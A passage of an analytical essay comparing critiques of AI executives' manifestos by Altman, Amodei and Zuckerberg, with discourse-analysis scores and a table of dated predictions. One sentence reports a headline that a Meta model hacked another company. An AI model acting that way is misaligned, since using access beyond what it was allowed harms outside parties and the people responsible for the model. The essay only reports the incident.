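Amodei's teleology is political. He argues that ordinary intuitions about fairness, followed through, lead to democracy and the rule of law. He says this is "where humanity was already headed" and that AI can get us there sooner. A reader who accepts this may feel that opposing AI means opposing moral progress. Barkett finds the most extreme form of the idea in "eternal 1991", Amodei's phrase for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Barkett says Amodei admits that democracy is fragile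 and then projects its permanent victory.

Amodei is more cautious in the passage itself. He writes that if a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI and uses it wisely, this "could optimistically lead to" an eternal 1991. Shortly before, he warns that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". "Eternal 1991" is still a grand phrase, and Barkett is right that Amodei treats his own political values as humanity's natural destination, but Amodei is expressing a conditional hope, not making a promise.

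Both authors admit to difficulties. Barkett describes *qualified acknowledgment* as naming a real problem, explaining why people will get over it, and returning to an unchanged forecast. Altman does this with jobs when he writes that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. The analogy puts a reader who worries about unemployment in the place of a lamplighter who can't picture the prosperity ahead, but it leaves out the years in which actual lamplighters had to find other work.

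Amodei is a harder case, because he uses his five limits to try to work out where intelligence would *not* help much. Barkett thinks their main effect is to make optimistic figures look like the results of a calculation. Amodei himself calls the tenfold increase in discoveries a guess. But Barkett quotes the passage without its middle, where the limits do lower the forecast. Amodei explains there that he doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and some can't begin until others have finished. He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year.

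*Implicit indispensability* is Barkett's term for making a company seem necessary to the future while hardly mentioning it and never presenting it as a business. Barkett lists five ways of doing this:

- The author's "we" slides between humanity and the company.
- The company's technical programme appears as the answer to humanity's problems.
- Nobody else who might solve those problems comes into view.
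- The author's closeness to the technology gives him the authority to predict, and his predictions make him seem more necessary.
- Stopping seems to mean abandoning the sick and the poor.

Altman never names OpenAI. He writes that "we will solve the remaining problems", where "we" presumably means AI researchers. He also writes that "we need to drive down the cost of compute", where "we" could mean everyone, though OpenAI itself needed cheap computing power.

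Amodei names Anthropic four times (Barkett counts two), always in passing, and does not discuss its revenue or investors. In his closing thanks, he credits the winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, including his competitor Hassabis, with "showing us all the way".

Barkett also argues that these futures leave people out, since the poor countries that would benefit most have no part in designing them. Amodei's essay contains better evidence of this than the examples Barkett uses. Amodei describes an "opt-out problem", in which people refuse what AI offers, and he compares these people to the anti-vaccine movement. He rejects coercion and hopes that a better understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help, will change their minds. Near the end he acknowledges that some people may not want the world he describes, but when he discusses opting out he doesn't consider that people might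 have good reasons to refuse.

### Position, imitation or advertising?

Competitors have reasons to tell different stories, yet these two companies told the same story in different styles. Both work at the technical frontier, with enormous sums at stake, little settled regulation and a public suspicious of their motives. Barkett's main inference is that companies in this position are drawn towards a story that makes their authority look natural. The claim is modest, since position explains only part of the likeness and other AI companies need not write the same way.

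The similarity could also come from imitation. Barkett grants that companies in a young field may all gain by promoting the same future, since it makes the whole field respectable, but argues that imitation is unlikely to explain all of the similarity because the essays share a deep structure despite large differences in style. That conclusion seems hasty, since a writer can easily borrow an argument and keep his own style, and Amodei published second. He had also worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, so he and Altman had absorbed many of the same ideas about AI before they became competitors.

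Others see the essays as a way to raise money. The Algorithmic Bridge found a message to investors in Altman's essay, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it a sales pitch, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Barkett considers this explanation incomplete, because the essays also give their authors authority. Publication dates could help separate the two explanations. If executives mostly publish their visions while raising money, advertising is the better explanation. Altman's essay coincided with a funding round, but Barkett does not look for other cases.

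Barkett's best reply is to the possible objection that Amodei's opening is just what any careful writer does before making bold claims. Barkett argues that an ordinary hedge qualifies a particular claim, while self-exemption dismisses a whole category of criticism and leaves the claims as large as before. The test is whether a caveat narrows what follows, introduces real alternatives or still applies in the rest of the essay.

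This test is useful because an author can pass it. Barkett applies it to Amodei's opening and finds that he fails. The result for the whole essay is more mixed, because Amodei also limits his forecast. He puts the copying of human minds into software outside his ten-year window, doubts that AI could run an economy, and denies that it will inherently favour democracy.

Without the test, it is hard to think of an essay that would count against Barkett's reading. Barkett could call an author overconfident for leaving out the risks, but could also say that an author who includes them is absorbing them into his optimism. An author who never mentions his company could be accused of implying that it is indispensable, and one who does mention it could be accused of advertising. Barkett doesn't describe an essay that would avoid these criticisms, but we can imagine one. Its author would name a result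 that would make him stop. He would describe an alternative, such as a slower schedule or a publicly owned laboratory, and argue against it. He would also tell readers how much his company stands to earn if they agree with him.

The study also needs a comparison. If a university scientist with nothing to sell wrote a hopeful essay about AI and used the same four operations, those operations would belong to hopeful essays in general, and the companies' position would explain little. Barkett did not examine such a text. Barkett also argues that there was no comparable company to examine, because no third one combined a strong emphasis on safety, a policy-minded public face, a place at the technical frontier and claims about the fate of civilisation. Google DeepMind seems to qualify. The last condition is also partly circular, since grand claims about civilisation are much of what the theory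 is meant to explain.

### Making companies state their interests

Barkett suggests remedies for specific rhetorical operations. To counter teleological naturalization, Barkett proposes forums that would identify the points where AI development could go another way and treat each as someone's choice. To counter implicit indispensability, Barkett wants settings where companies must present their interests as interests, on equal terms with everyone else's. Barkett thinks general appeals for humility won't achieve much because the executives have already expressed humility in print.

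If Altman made his remark about driving down the cost of compute in a forum of the first kind, somebody would ask what happens if a country builds half as many data centres, or owns them publicly, and who gets to decide. In a forum of the second kind, OpenAI would have to add that it buys vast amounts of computing power and would gain if others helped to pay for it. Its negotiations with Microsoft over the AGI clause were a private version of this.

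Barkett admits that such forums would be difficult to design. Citizens' panels on nuclear waste can weigh trade-offs that experts roughly understand, but AI developers are themselves unsure what their next systems will be able to do. The remedies don't depend on the theory, an advantage Barkett does not claim for them. Making companies state their interests would be useful even if the essays were only advertising.

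### Three later essays

Barkett's evidence ends in 2024. The judgements below apply the four operations to three later essays, which Barkett might well read differently.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman announces that "the takeoff has started". He says the scientific insights behind systems such as GPT-4 were the hard part. From here, he predicts, AI will speed up AI research, robots will build more robots, and the cost of intelligence will fall towards the cost of electricity. He adds that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He proposes first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

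Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was twice the length of his first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought it a must-read more for its remedies than for its warnings. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote it to jar people and start a public debate. He asks readers to imagine advising a government on national security when a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027. He would worry about the country's own intentions, terrorists or dictators using its people, mass unemployment, and side effects nobody foresees. His defences against the first danger include training models on a written constitution of values, studying their inner workings, monitoring them in use and passing laws.

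In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg offers a balance of power as the answer to nearly every danger. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, business and even the control of AI itself. He wants laboratories to give the government early versions of new models, and he warns against any policy that delays American releases "even by a month".

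| Operation | Altman, 2025 | Amodei, 2026 | Zuckerberg, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Hardly | Yes | Yes, but he disowns power rather than prophecy |
| Teleological naturalization | Yes | Yes for AI's arrival, no for the outcome | Yes for AI's arrival, no for the outcome |
| Qualified acknowledgment | Yes | Only in part, since the risks lead to proposals | Yes |
| Implicit indispensability | No, he names OpenAI | No, he names Anthropic and the commercial race | He names Meta but not its main business |

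Self-exemption fits Amodei best, as it did in 2024. This time he distances himself from "doomerism", which he defines as thinking about AI's risks in a "quasi-religious way". (Barkett attributes that word to the 2024 essay, but Amodei used it in this one.) But he has already announced in his opening paragraph that humanity is entering a "rite of passage" that will test the species. He also writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", then a few paragraphs later gives powerful AI "a very strong chance" of arriving within a few years. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed about AI than Amodei is, complains that Amodei tries to look like the sensible middle by attacking anyone who speaks too plainly.

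Zuckerberg instead distances himself from other AI developers, criticising them for gloom and for wanting to concentrate power. He says that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how companies deploy superintelligence. He backs this up with a commitment that the 2024 essays lack, which is that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. By Barkett's test, this commitment is more than a hedge. But Zuckerberg also describes Meta as "a founder-controlled company", and a founder with control can usually replace directors who disagree with him.

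All three executives treat the arrival of very capable AI as more or less settled. Altman writes that we are "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. Amodei compares it to adolescence, which nobody chooses to go through, and calls this rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Zuckerberg closes by writing that the "arc of human civilization" bends towards giving people more power. But Amodei and Zuckerberg leave the outcome open. Amodei thinks it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough, and Zuckerberg predicts a worse future if other laboratories lead. Barkett says that alternative futures don't appear in the 2024 essays, but Zuckerberg presents his competitors' plans as alternatives and argues against them at length.

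Altman's handling of risk is close to a textbook case of qualified acknowledgment. He writes that "whole classes of jobs" will go, but that the world will get rich so quickly that new policies will become possible. He also imagines a medieval farmer who would think our jobs fake, a device like his earlier lamplighter. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine. Alignment is a partial exception, because Altman makes it the first step, before wide distribution.

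Zuckerberg reverses that order. He argues that people won't adopt personal agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, we will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This confuses popularity with safety. Social media feeds, many of them Meta's, are a counterexample. Billions of people use them, yet Altman had already described them in *The Gentle Singularity* as misaligned AI because they satisfy people's short-term preferences, keep them scrolling and override what they want in the long run.

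Amodei, too, had anticipated part of Zuckerberg's case. He doubts that a large number of AI systems would keep one another in check as people do. Companies train and align their models with similar techniques, so the models may all fail in the same way. Most of the systems in use may also be built on a few base models. Where attack is easier than defence, a small number of bad systems could do great damage. Zuckerberg calls for several frontier laboratories whose models have different values, but this answers the objection only if those models fail independently.

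Risk changes the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, unlike in Altman's essay. Amodei reassures readers that "our odds are good", but he concludes that the commercial race will make it harder to focus on safety and that companies can't be left to solve this voluntarily. He supports laws requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety practices, with stricter rules if the evidence of danger grows. Quartz summarizes his thesis as saying that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, and notes that he argues this from a position funded by venture capital.

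Implicit indispensability describes these essays least well, because the companies now state their role openly. Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". When he writes that "we" are building a brain for the world, he adds in brackets that he means the whole industry, a clarification that Barkett found lacking in 2024. Zuckerberg openly asks for Meta's principles to lead.

Although Zuckerberg names Meta in his essay, he says little about how it makes money. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram". Meta took $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. Zuckerberg mentions a paid tier and an auction for computing power, but a reader would not learn from him that the company offering everyone a personal agent depends on selling their attention to advertisers.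 Barkett's demand that companies appear as commercial actors would still apply to this essay.

### Why write a manifesto about the inevitable?

In Fast Company Middle East, Hoque separates two claims about AI's inevitability that the executives run together. He accepts the weaker claim, that AI is inevitable because existing knowledge, systems and commercial motives won't vanish. He rejects the stronger claim, that superintelligence, huge construction programmes and rapid adoption throughout the economy are also inevitable, because these still depend on human choices. He quotes a later passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* in which Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Hoque adds that nobody writes manifestos about the sunrise, so the executives must know that the future they describe isn't certain.

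That last step doesn't quite follow. Weather forecasters issue urgent warnings about storms nobody can stop, because people can still prepare, and Amodei presents his 2026 essay as a similar kind of warning. But Hoque is right that the executives' requests show where choices remain. Altman asks for chips and energy, and Zuckerberg wants faster construction of data centres and looser restrictions on training data. If people can refuse these requests, they can also change how fast AI develops and who controls it.

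Slashdot's *Why Are Big Tech CEOs Writing Long Manifestos About AI?* recounts that the BBC asked two outsiders about the executives' motives in August 2026. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thought the executives feel they are living through a decisive moment and must do what they can to shape it. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, pointed instead to growing public anger over jobs and the environment. Zuckerberg had promised an abundance of jobs after Meta had cut about 8,000 of its own, a tenth of its workforce. He also published his essay days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Smith and Lalka may both be right, since an executive can believe in his mission and still publish an essay about it when the timing suits him.

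The BBC doubted that the manifestos were winning over the general public. Barkett's study cannot settle whether they were, and it lists how different publics read the essays among the topics for future research.

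## How far do the executives differ, and how has their tone changed?

Barkett compared two essays from the same autumn, too few to show how much the executives differ as a group or whether any of them has changed his tone. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) used a larger sample and began by defining an "AI executive elite" of 19 people. It includes the chief executives and technology chiefs of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market, and partners in large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He added Nvidia's top two executives, and also Zuckerberg and Musk because of their public influence.

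He then searched for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words in which these people discussed how technology or AI affects society. He started from 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. The search produced 32 texts. He ranked the writers by how much they had written and on how many occasions, and kept two texts each by the top seven: Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The latest of these 14 texts is from February 2025.

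### A doctrine in four parts

Pérez-Urbina looked in these texts for what he calls the *Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology's superiority at solving complex social problems. He assembled it from the work of four earlier critics. Suppose that children in the poorer schools of a city are falling behind in reading. A believer in the doctrine would go wrong in four ways:

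- *Tech goggles* (Ben Green's term): he sees a technical problem, such as a test score that software could raise.
- *Solutionism* (Evgeny Morozov): he looks for a single fix, say an AI tutor for every child, and wants it in every school quickly.
- *Techno-chauvinism* (Meredith Broussard): he assumes that the tutor must be better than smaller classes or more teachers.
- *The cult of technology* (Kentaro Toyama): he has an almost religious faith that such tools will transform the children's lives.

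Each habit encourages the next, and the faith they end in makes him more likely to put the goggles on again when he meets another problem. Pérez-Urbina does not claim that people hold the doctrine consciously.

He coded every text sentence by sentence. Twelve codes mark the doctrine, three for each part, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more record whether an author acknowledges, addresses or dismisses concerns about AI. A sentence can have several codes. For example, he gave "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" one code for presenting technology as the driver of progress and another for promising a utopian future.

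To compare texts of different lengths, he converts the counts to a rate per thousand words. He multiplies each rate by a weight of 1 or 2, giving the higher weight to what he considers the doctrine's central beliefs and the most forceful responses. Adding up the results gives a *pro* score and an *anti* score, from which he calculates two measures:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

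Positive adherence means a text leans towards the doctrine. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for one that gives both sides equal weight.

In his worked example, a text has 2,000 words. Six sentences present technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four overemphasise efficiency (weight 1). At three and two per thousand words, they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Replies to concerns add 2 points for reinforcing the doctrine, which makes a pro score of 10. Sentences contradicting the doctrine contribute 1 point and replies that counteract it contribute 4, which makes an anti score of 5. Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. The text favours the doctrine but includes a fair amount of opposing material.

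### What the scores show

The executives differ a good deal, though the typical text leans moderately towards the doctrine and is fairly one-sided. Both of Andreessen's texts are extreme in their support. Amodei's remarks to the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 are at the opposite extreme. In them he explained Anthropic's policy of tying stricter safeguards to more capable models. A chapter that Taneja wrote with Kevin Maney in 2022 is almost perfectly balanced.

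Few of the executives directly contradict the doctrine's central beliefs. In ten of the 14 texts, Pérez-Urbina found both a promise of utopia and the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. He thinks the combination is persuasive because each idea supports the other. Together they make enormous spending on AI look justified and make people who urge caution look like opponents of progress.

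His other main finding is that in 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledges a risk and then uses a rhetorical move to manage, justify or resolve it in the doctrine's favour. The exception is Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which acknowledges no risks. Pérez-Urbina considers the pattern especially insidious when the proposed remedy is more technology. Readers who see this often enough may come to think that better technology is the commonsense answer to technology's harms, and that other remedies are impractical.

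That may be so, but the pattern appears in every text that admits a risk, including the Amodei speech that scored as the most hostile to the doctrine, so it can't help a reader tell an evasive author from a serious one. His main illustration doesn't fit very well either. In the passage he quotes from Taneja and Maney, the remedy is largely commercial, since they predict that responsible companies "will win in the years to come", and the warning about a rogue AI comes after the remedy.

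### Did ChatGPT change the tone?

Five of the seven executives scored higher on adherence in their second text than in their first, and four of them also became less balanced. Suleyman moved the other way. Pérez-Urbina links the general rise to the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He suggests that technical breakthroughs inspired awe, that investors' money encouraged companies to put AI into everything, and that competition with China gave them a reason to hurry. He also thinks some executives were reacting against the talk of safety that dominated early 2023.

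The dates of the texts make this hard to establish.

| Author | First text | Second text | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Newspaper article, July 2024 | Essay, September 2024 | Rose |
| Amodei | Summit remarks, November 2023 | Essay, October 2024 | Rose |
| Andreessen | Blog post, June 2023 | Manifesto, October 2023 | Rose |
| Khosla | Blog post, 2017 | Essay, September 2024 | Rose |
| Pichai | Newspaper article, January 2020 | Summit speech, February 2025 | Rose |
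| Suleyman | Book chapter, September 2023 | Journal article, January 2024 | Fell |
| Taneja | Book chapter, 2018 | Book chapter, 2022 | Did not rise |

Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT's release and one from after it. Taneja wrote both of his before, and the other four wrote both of theirs after. So the evidence that the release changed what individual executives say comes from two people.

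Pérez-Urbina also points out that four of the five texts that did most to marginalise concerns date from after the release, but so do ten of the 14 texts in the corpus. A random choice of five texts would include at least four from that period slightly over half the time. He has better evidence that the executives grew further apart. The six texts he lists as the most extreme, four for the doctrine and two against, all appeared after the release, which would happen only about 7% of the time if six texts were chosen at random.

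### Pichai, Khosla and Altman

Pichai's two texts sound very different. In January 2020 he wrote in the Financial Times that AI "needs to be regulated. It is too important not to", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Five years later, in *The AI Action Summit*, Pichai (2025) told political leaders in Paris that history might remember the moment as the start of "a golden age of innovation" and that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Pérez-Urbina scores the article as slightly opposed to the doctrine and the speech as strongly for it.

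But Pichai was addressing different audiences. He was in Brussels on the day his 2020 article drew attention, and Drozdiak (2020), in *A.I. needs to be regulated*, reported it as a call for coordinated American and European rules. According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), the message throughout the three days in Paris was that AI's opportunities far outweigh its threats, and Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, also used his speech to urge acceleration. In Paris, Pichai still wanted countries to align their rules, and he still mentioned inaccuracy, deepfakes and the effect on jobs, though only in a few lines among many examples of AI's benefits.

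A fairer comparison would use speeches from the same kind of occasion. Pichai spoke at the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026, and Google published the speech as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026). He evidently had not returned to the caution of 2020, but the corpus has no summit speech from that year to compare with these two.

Khosla's change is easier to believe, because he reversed himself on a specific question. In 2017 he argued in *AI: Scary for the Right Reasons* (Khosla) that the most immediate danger was governments and other bad actors using AI for their own ends, but he also wrote that the possibility of AI overlords was "certainly worth discussing". In December 2023 he called the existential risk from sentient AI "not worthy of conversation", according to *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk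 of sentient …* (Robison, 2023). By then his firm had been an investor in OpenAI for several years. That investment may have influenced him, though he may also have been tired of the subject after a year of constant discussion.

Khosla's second text in the corpus, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, compares AI's effect on the brain with the steam engine's effect on muscle. The study's reference list cites the 3,150-word summary of this essay, not the full version, which is four times as long. Writers who shorten their own work usually keep the claims and cut the qualifications, so the full essay might have scored as more balanced. Khosla seems to think the essay contains an important qualification. Fortune (2026) reported that when Musk predicted money would no longer matter in 2036, Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" and linked to the 2024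 essay.

Altman's two texts are only two months apart. In July 2024 he asked in The Washington Post whether democracies or authoritarian governments would control AI, and Pérez-Urbina finds that article moderately favourable to the doctrine. He ranks *The Intelligence Age*, from September, among the most extreme texts in the corpus. The difference probably reflects audience and purpose rather than a large change in Altman's beliefs, since in July he was making a political argument to newspaper readers, and in September he was writing on his own website about what he hoped AI would bring.

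Pérez-Urbina warns that differences like these may reflect the audience and the occasion. Comparing only two texts can also mislead. Amodei seemed to be moving towards optimism between his 2023 speech and his 2024 essay, but his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mostly about danger.

### Is *Machines of Loving Grace* benign?

Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both analysed Amodei's 2024 essay and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Barkett sees the same underlying structure in it as in Altman's. Pérez-Urbina uses it and Suleyman's January 2024 article as his two examples of *benign techno-optimism*. Benign techno-optimists have high hopes of technology, some of which he codes as utopian or almost magical, but they deny that it brings progress by itself and propose remedies that are not mainly technical. They treat technology as a powerful tool that society has to steer, whereas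 believers in the full doctrine expect society to adapt to the technology.

Much in the essay supports him, including the limits Amodei sets on his forecasts and his doubts that AI will favour democracy. Amodei also says that rapid growth in poor countries is "not what happens by default", and that bringing new treatments to them will take philanthropy and political advocacy as well as science.

Barkett could cite other sentences by Amodei in reply. In his opening, Amodei writes that AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem "inevitable", unless the risks derail everything. Near the end he calls his vision "overdetermined", as though many different attempts to imagine a good world would produce roughly the same result.

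The executives' writing contains both caveats and promises, and the two methods treat them differently. Pérez-Urbina scores each caveat and promise separately, so he can see how much of a long essay an author spends on doubt, but his scores can't show whether the doubt affects the conclusion. Barkett examines that effect, but concentrating on a few prominent passages can make it easy to misjudge how much of the text is doubt and how much is promise. Pérez-Urbina also has no code for a company's role in the story, so an author's score wouldn't change if "we" meant humanity on one line and his own firm on the next.

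The two findings are therefore more compatible than they look. Amodei can be moderate about what technology will achieve by itself and still make companies like his seem necessary. Pérez-Urbina raises this possibility when he asks whether benign techno-optimism might be a more sophisticated way of protecting the industry's central role. On inevitability, each is right about part of the essay. Amodei treats the arrival of powerful AI as more or less certain, as Barkett says, but he leaves much of the outcome, especially in politics, to human effort.

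Pérez-Urbina is less clear about the category than about the essay. He introduces benign techno-optimism as a form of the doctrine, which is hard to reconcile with his later use of it as an example of "truly anti-TSD discourse" (TSD is his abbreviation for the doctrine).

His results also complicate Barkett's explanation. If a company's position pushes its leader towards a particular story, Amodei should have told much the same story in November 2023 and October 2024, since he held the same job at the same company. Yet one of his texts is the most hostile to the doctrine in the whole corpus, and the other is full of hope. Barkett could answer that the pressure applies to visionary essays and not to remarks at a safety summit, but then genre would matter at least as much as the company's position.

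### Does counting make the method more reliable?

Linguists have criticised critical discourse analysis since at least the 1990s. Pérez-Urbina cites Henry Widdowson, Michael Stubbs, Michael Toolan and Kieran O'Halloran, and sorts the objections into three groups. Analysts may read their own politics into a text. They may lack a systematic procedure, which lets them choose whichever passages suit their argument. They often assume that a text affects its readers or society without testing this.

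He designed his study to meet these objections. Fixed rules for choosing authors and texts make it harder to pick convenient examples, and coding whole texts prevents him from ignoring passages that don't fit. He used the scores to decide which patterns deserved close reading. To limit his own bias, he published his coding scheme and tried to read every text twice, once with sympathy and once with suspicion. He looks only for the causes of what the executives wrote and makes no claims about its effects on readers.

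The selection rules are an improvement on choosing two famous essays, but the protection against bias is much weaker because the numbers begin with one person's judgement of each sentence. Pérez-Urbina doesn't report asking a second person to code the texts independently, so we don't know how often another reader would have agreed with him. He is open about his sympathies, calling the paper "an anti-TSD piece of discourse from a concerned techno-optimist" and comparing the doctrine to an infection that his method can diagnose. Someone who thought the executives' optimism was reasonable might have coded many sentences differently.

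He also chose the weights, which matter a great deal. Acknowledging a risk earns one anti point, while proposing a technical solution earns two pro points. In his essay, Altman warns of wars over scarce AI and calls for cheaper computing power, both of which heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* highlights. The scoring seems fair here, because OpenAI also wants the solution Altman proposes.

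But suppose an engineer writes a thousand-word article with five warnings that a model might deceive its users, five proposals for better ways of inspecting its inner workings, and nothing else that earns a code. The article would have a pro score of 10 and an anti score of 5, the same as the worked example, and would count as favouring the doctrine. With equal weights, it would have an adherence of zero and perfect balance. An executive can lower his adherence by proposing a law and raise it by proposing research into making AI safe, even if the research would do more good.

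Other rules are just as debatable. An author gets a pro point for mentioning somebody else's criticism or for refuting a concern, whether or not the refutation is correct. The definition of the doctrine refers to *excessive* trust in technology, but judging whether trust is excessive requires knowing what the technology can do. The codes record how hopeful a sentence is, and a hopeful sentence may be true. Counting also gives every sentence with the same codes the same weight, although readers remember some far better than others. For example, Morris's (2024) report on Altman's essay took its headline, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, from a single sentence.

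Pérez-Urbina calls his measures heuristics for finding passages worth reading closely, and they work well for that. They are less suitable for describing the industry's leaders as a group. His sample leaves out Musk and Hassabis, who had published nothing that met his criteria when he collected the texts in March 2025, because they prefer interviews, podcasts and social media. It also leaves out Zuckerberg and Huang. The three investors wrote six of the 14 texts, including both of Andreessen's, so the average partly reflects how venture capitalists write.

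He only partly avoids the third objection by leaving out effects, because his claims about causes also need evidence. For example, he takes the fact that 18 of the 19 members of the elite did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models as a sign that they departed from the dominant concern with safety. Yet Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. They may have worried about safety but thought a pause was a bad idea.

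### How the industry talked when Altman was dismissed

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was chief executive again within five days. Thousands of people in and around the industry wrote about it online, and many also argued about what AI was and who should control it. *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) uses the episode to study how the executives' colleagues and admirers picture AI. Its approach, *controversy mapping*, relies on people stating their assumptions more openly during a dispute than when everyone agrees.

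The researchers collected 1,900 LinkedIn posts by searching for Altman's name in three forms. They used software to group the posts by the hashtags that appeared together, then read ten posts from each main group and the 50 posts tagging Altman that drew the most reactions. For X, formerly Twitter, they listed 101 organisations from Google searches for phrases such as "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI harms". They looked for up to three people's accounts at each organisation and gathered 1,700 posts. About 280 of these mentioned Altman or OpenAI, and the researchers read the most popular posts from the leading accounts in each group.

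The paper identifies three main pictures of AI in the LinkedIn posts. The first is *longtermism*, a term for giving great moral weight to the distant future. These users discussed whether OpenAI had secretly come close to AGI, and whether people would control such a machine or die out. In *techno-hagiography*, users treated Altman as a lone genius and his return as a hero's victory; one post described him as a "Tech Hercules". *Regulatory ambivalence* combined calls for AI governance with doubts that governments were competent to provide it. Some users in this group wanted the technology industry to govern itself better instead.

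Stanusch and Rogers argue that the industry uses such pictures to handle criticism in two ways. In *premediation*, people talk about a future event as if it had already begun, which draws attention away from present problems. In *preclusion*, they accept that a problem is real but present the industry as best placed to solve it. Pérez-Urbina found something close to preclusion in the executives' own texts, where they admit a risk and then propose a technical remedy.

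The researchers also found opposing views on X. Some users wanted urgent government regulation and distrusted the companies' promises to regulate themselves. Others criticised the dominance of white men in the industry's leadership and accused OpenAI's management of ignoring racism, including anti-Palestinian statements by one of its senior researchers. Stanusch and Rogers conclude that the industry's monopoly over the future "is not (yet) complete".

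The study offers some evidence on whether anyone besides the executives shares their visions, which close reading doesn't answer. At least some professionals do, and they retell them without being asked. But it is hard to say how many, or how sincerely, because LinkedIn users write partly to impress employers and customers. The researchers found that many used Altman's story to promote their own courses, companies or skills. They also paraphrased the posts to protect the writers' privacy, so other scholars can't check the original wording.

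The contrast between the two platforms may be largely due to how the researchers chose the posts. On LinkedIn they searched for Altman's name, which people often tag when they admire him. On X they began with organisations, many of them found by searching for work on ethics, justice and harms. Even so, they found no distinct group of posts on either platform about AI's effect on the climate or working conditions.

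## How have the executives' dated predictions turned out?

Pérez-Urbina's scores can't show whether an executive's prediction came true, which readers can check only once the date the speaker named has arrived. Hardly anyone can yet check the promises of deep hype, but a fair number of smaller predictions had fallen due by December 2026.

### Fourteen predictions

A prediction can be judged fairly only by the speaker's own words. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. An agent carries out a task by itself, step by step, instead of only answering questions. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* merged his two sentences into a promise of AGI in 2025, and treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Altman's actual prediction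 was early, rather than simply wrong like the one in the headline.

The scores below are therefore based on what an ordinary listener would have understood each claim to mean. The deadline is the end of the period or range the speaker named. A prediction *came true* if all of it had happened by then, and *came true late* if it happened afterwards but before 5 December 2026. It *failed* if the deadline has passed and it hasn't happened. It is *too vague to score* if he gave no latest date, or if reasonable readers could not agree on whether it had happened. Words such as "may" and "probably" don't change the score, since almost every forecast contains one, but they make a miss more forgivable.

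| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Even odds of AGI by 2028 | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 | Failed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025, within two years | April 2026 | Failed |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | None | Too vague to score |
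| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | None | Too vague to score |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 the first agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Came true late, in software |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Within two or three years, models that gradually become better than us at almost everything | January 2028 | Not yet due |
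| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI probably three to five years away | January 2030 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Failed |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | An end to disease, maybe within a decade or so | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs could go, and unemployment could reach 10–20%, in one to five years | May 2030 | Not yet due |
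| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that can work out novel insights | End of 2026 | Came true |
| Altman for OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern by September 2026 | September 2026 | Came true, by OpenAI's own measure |
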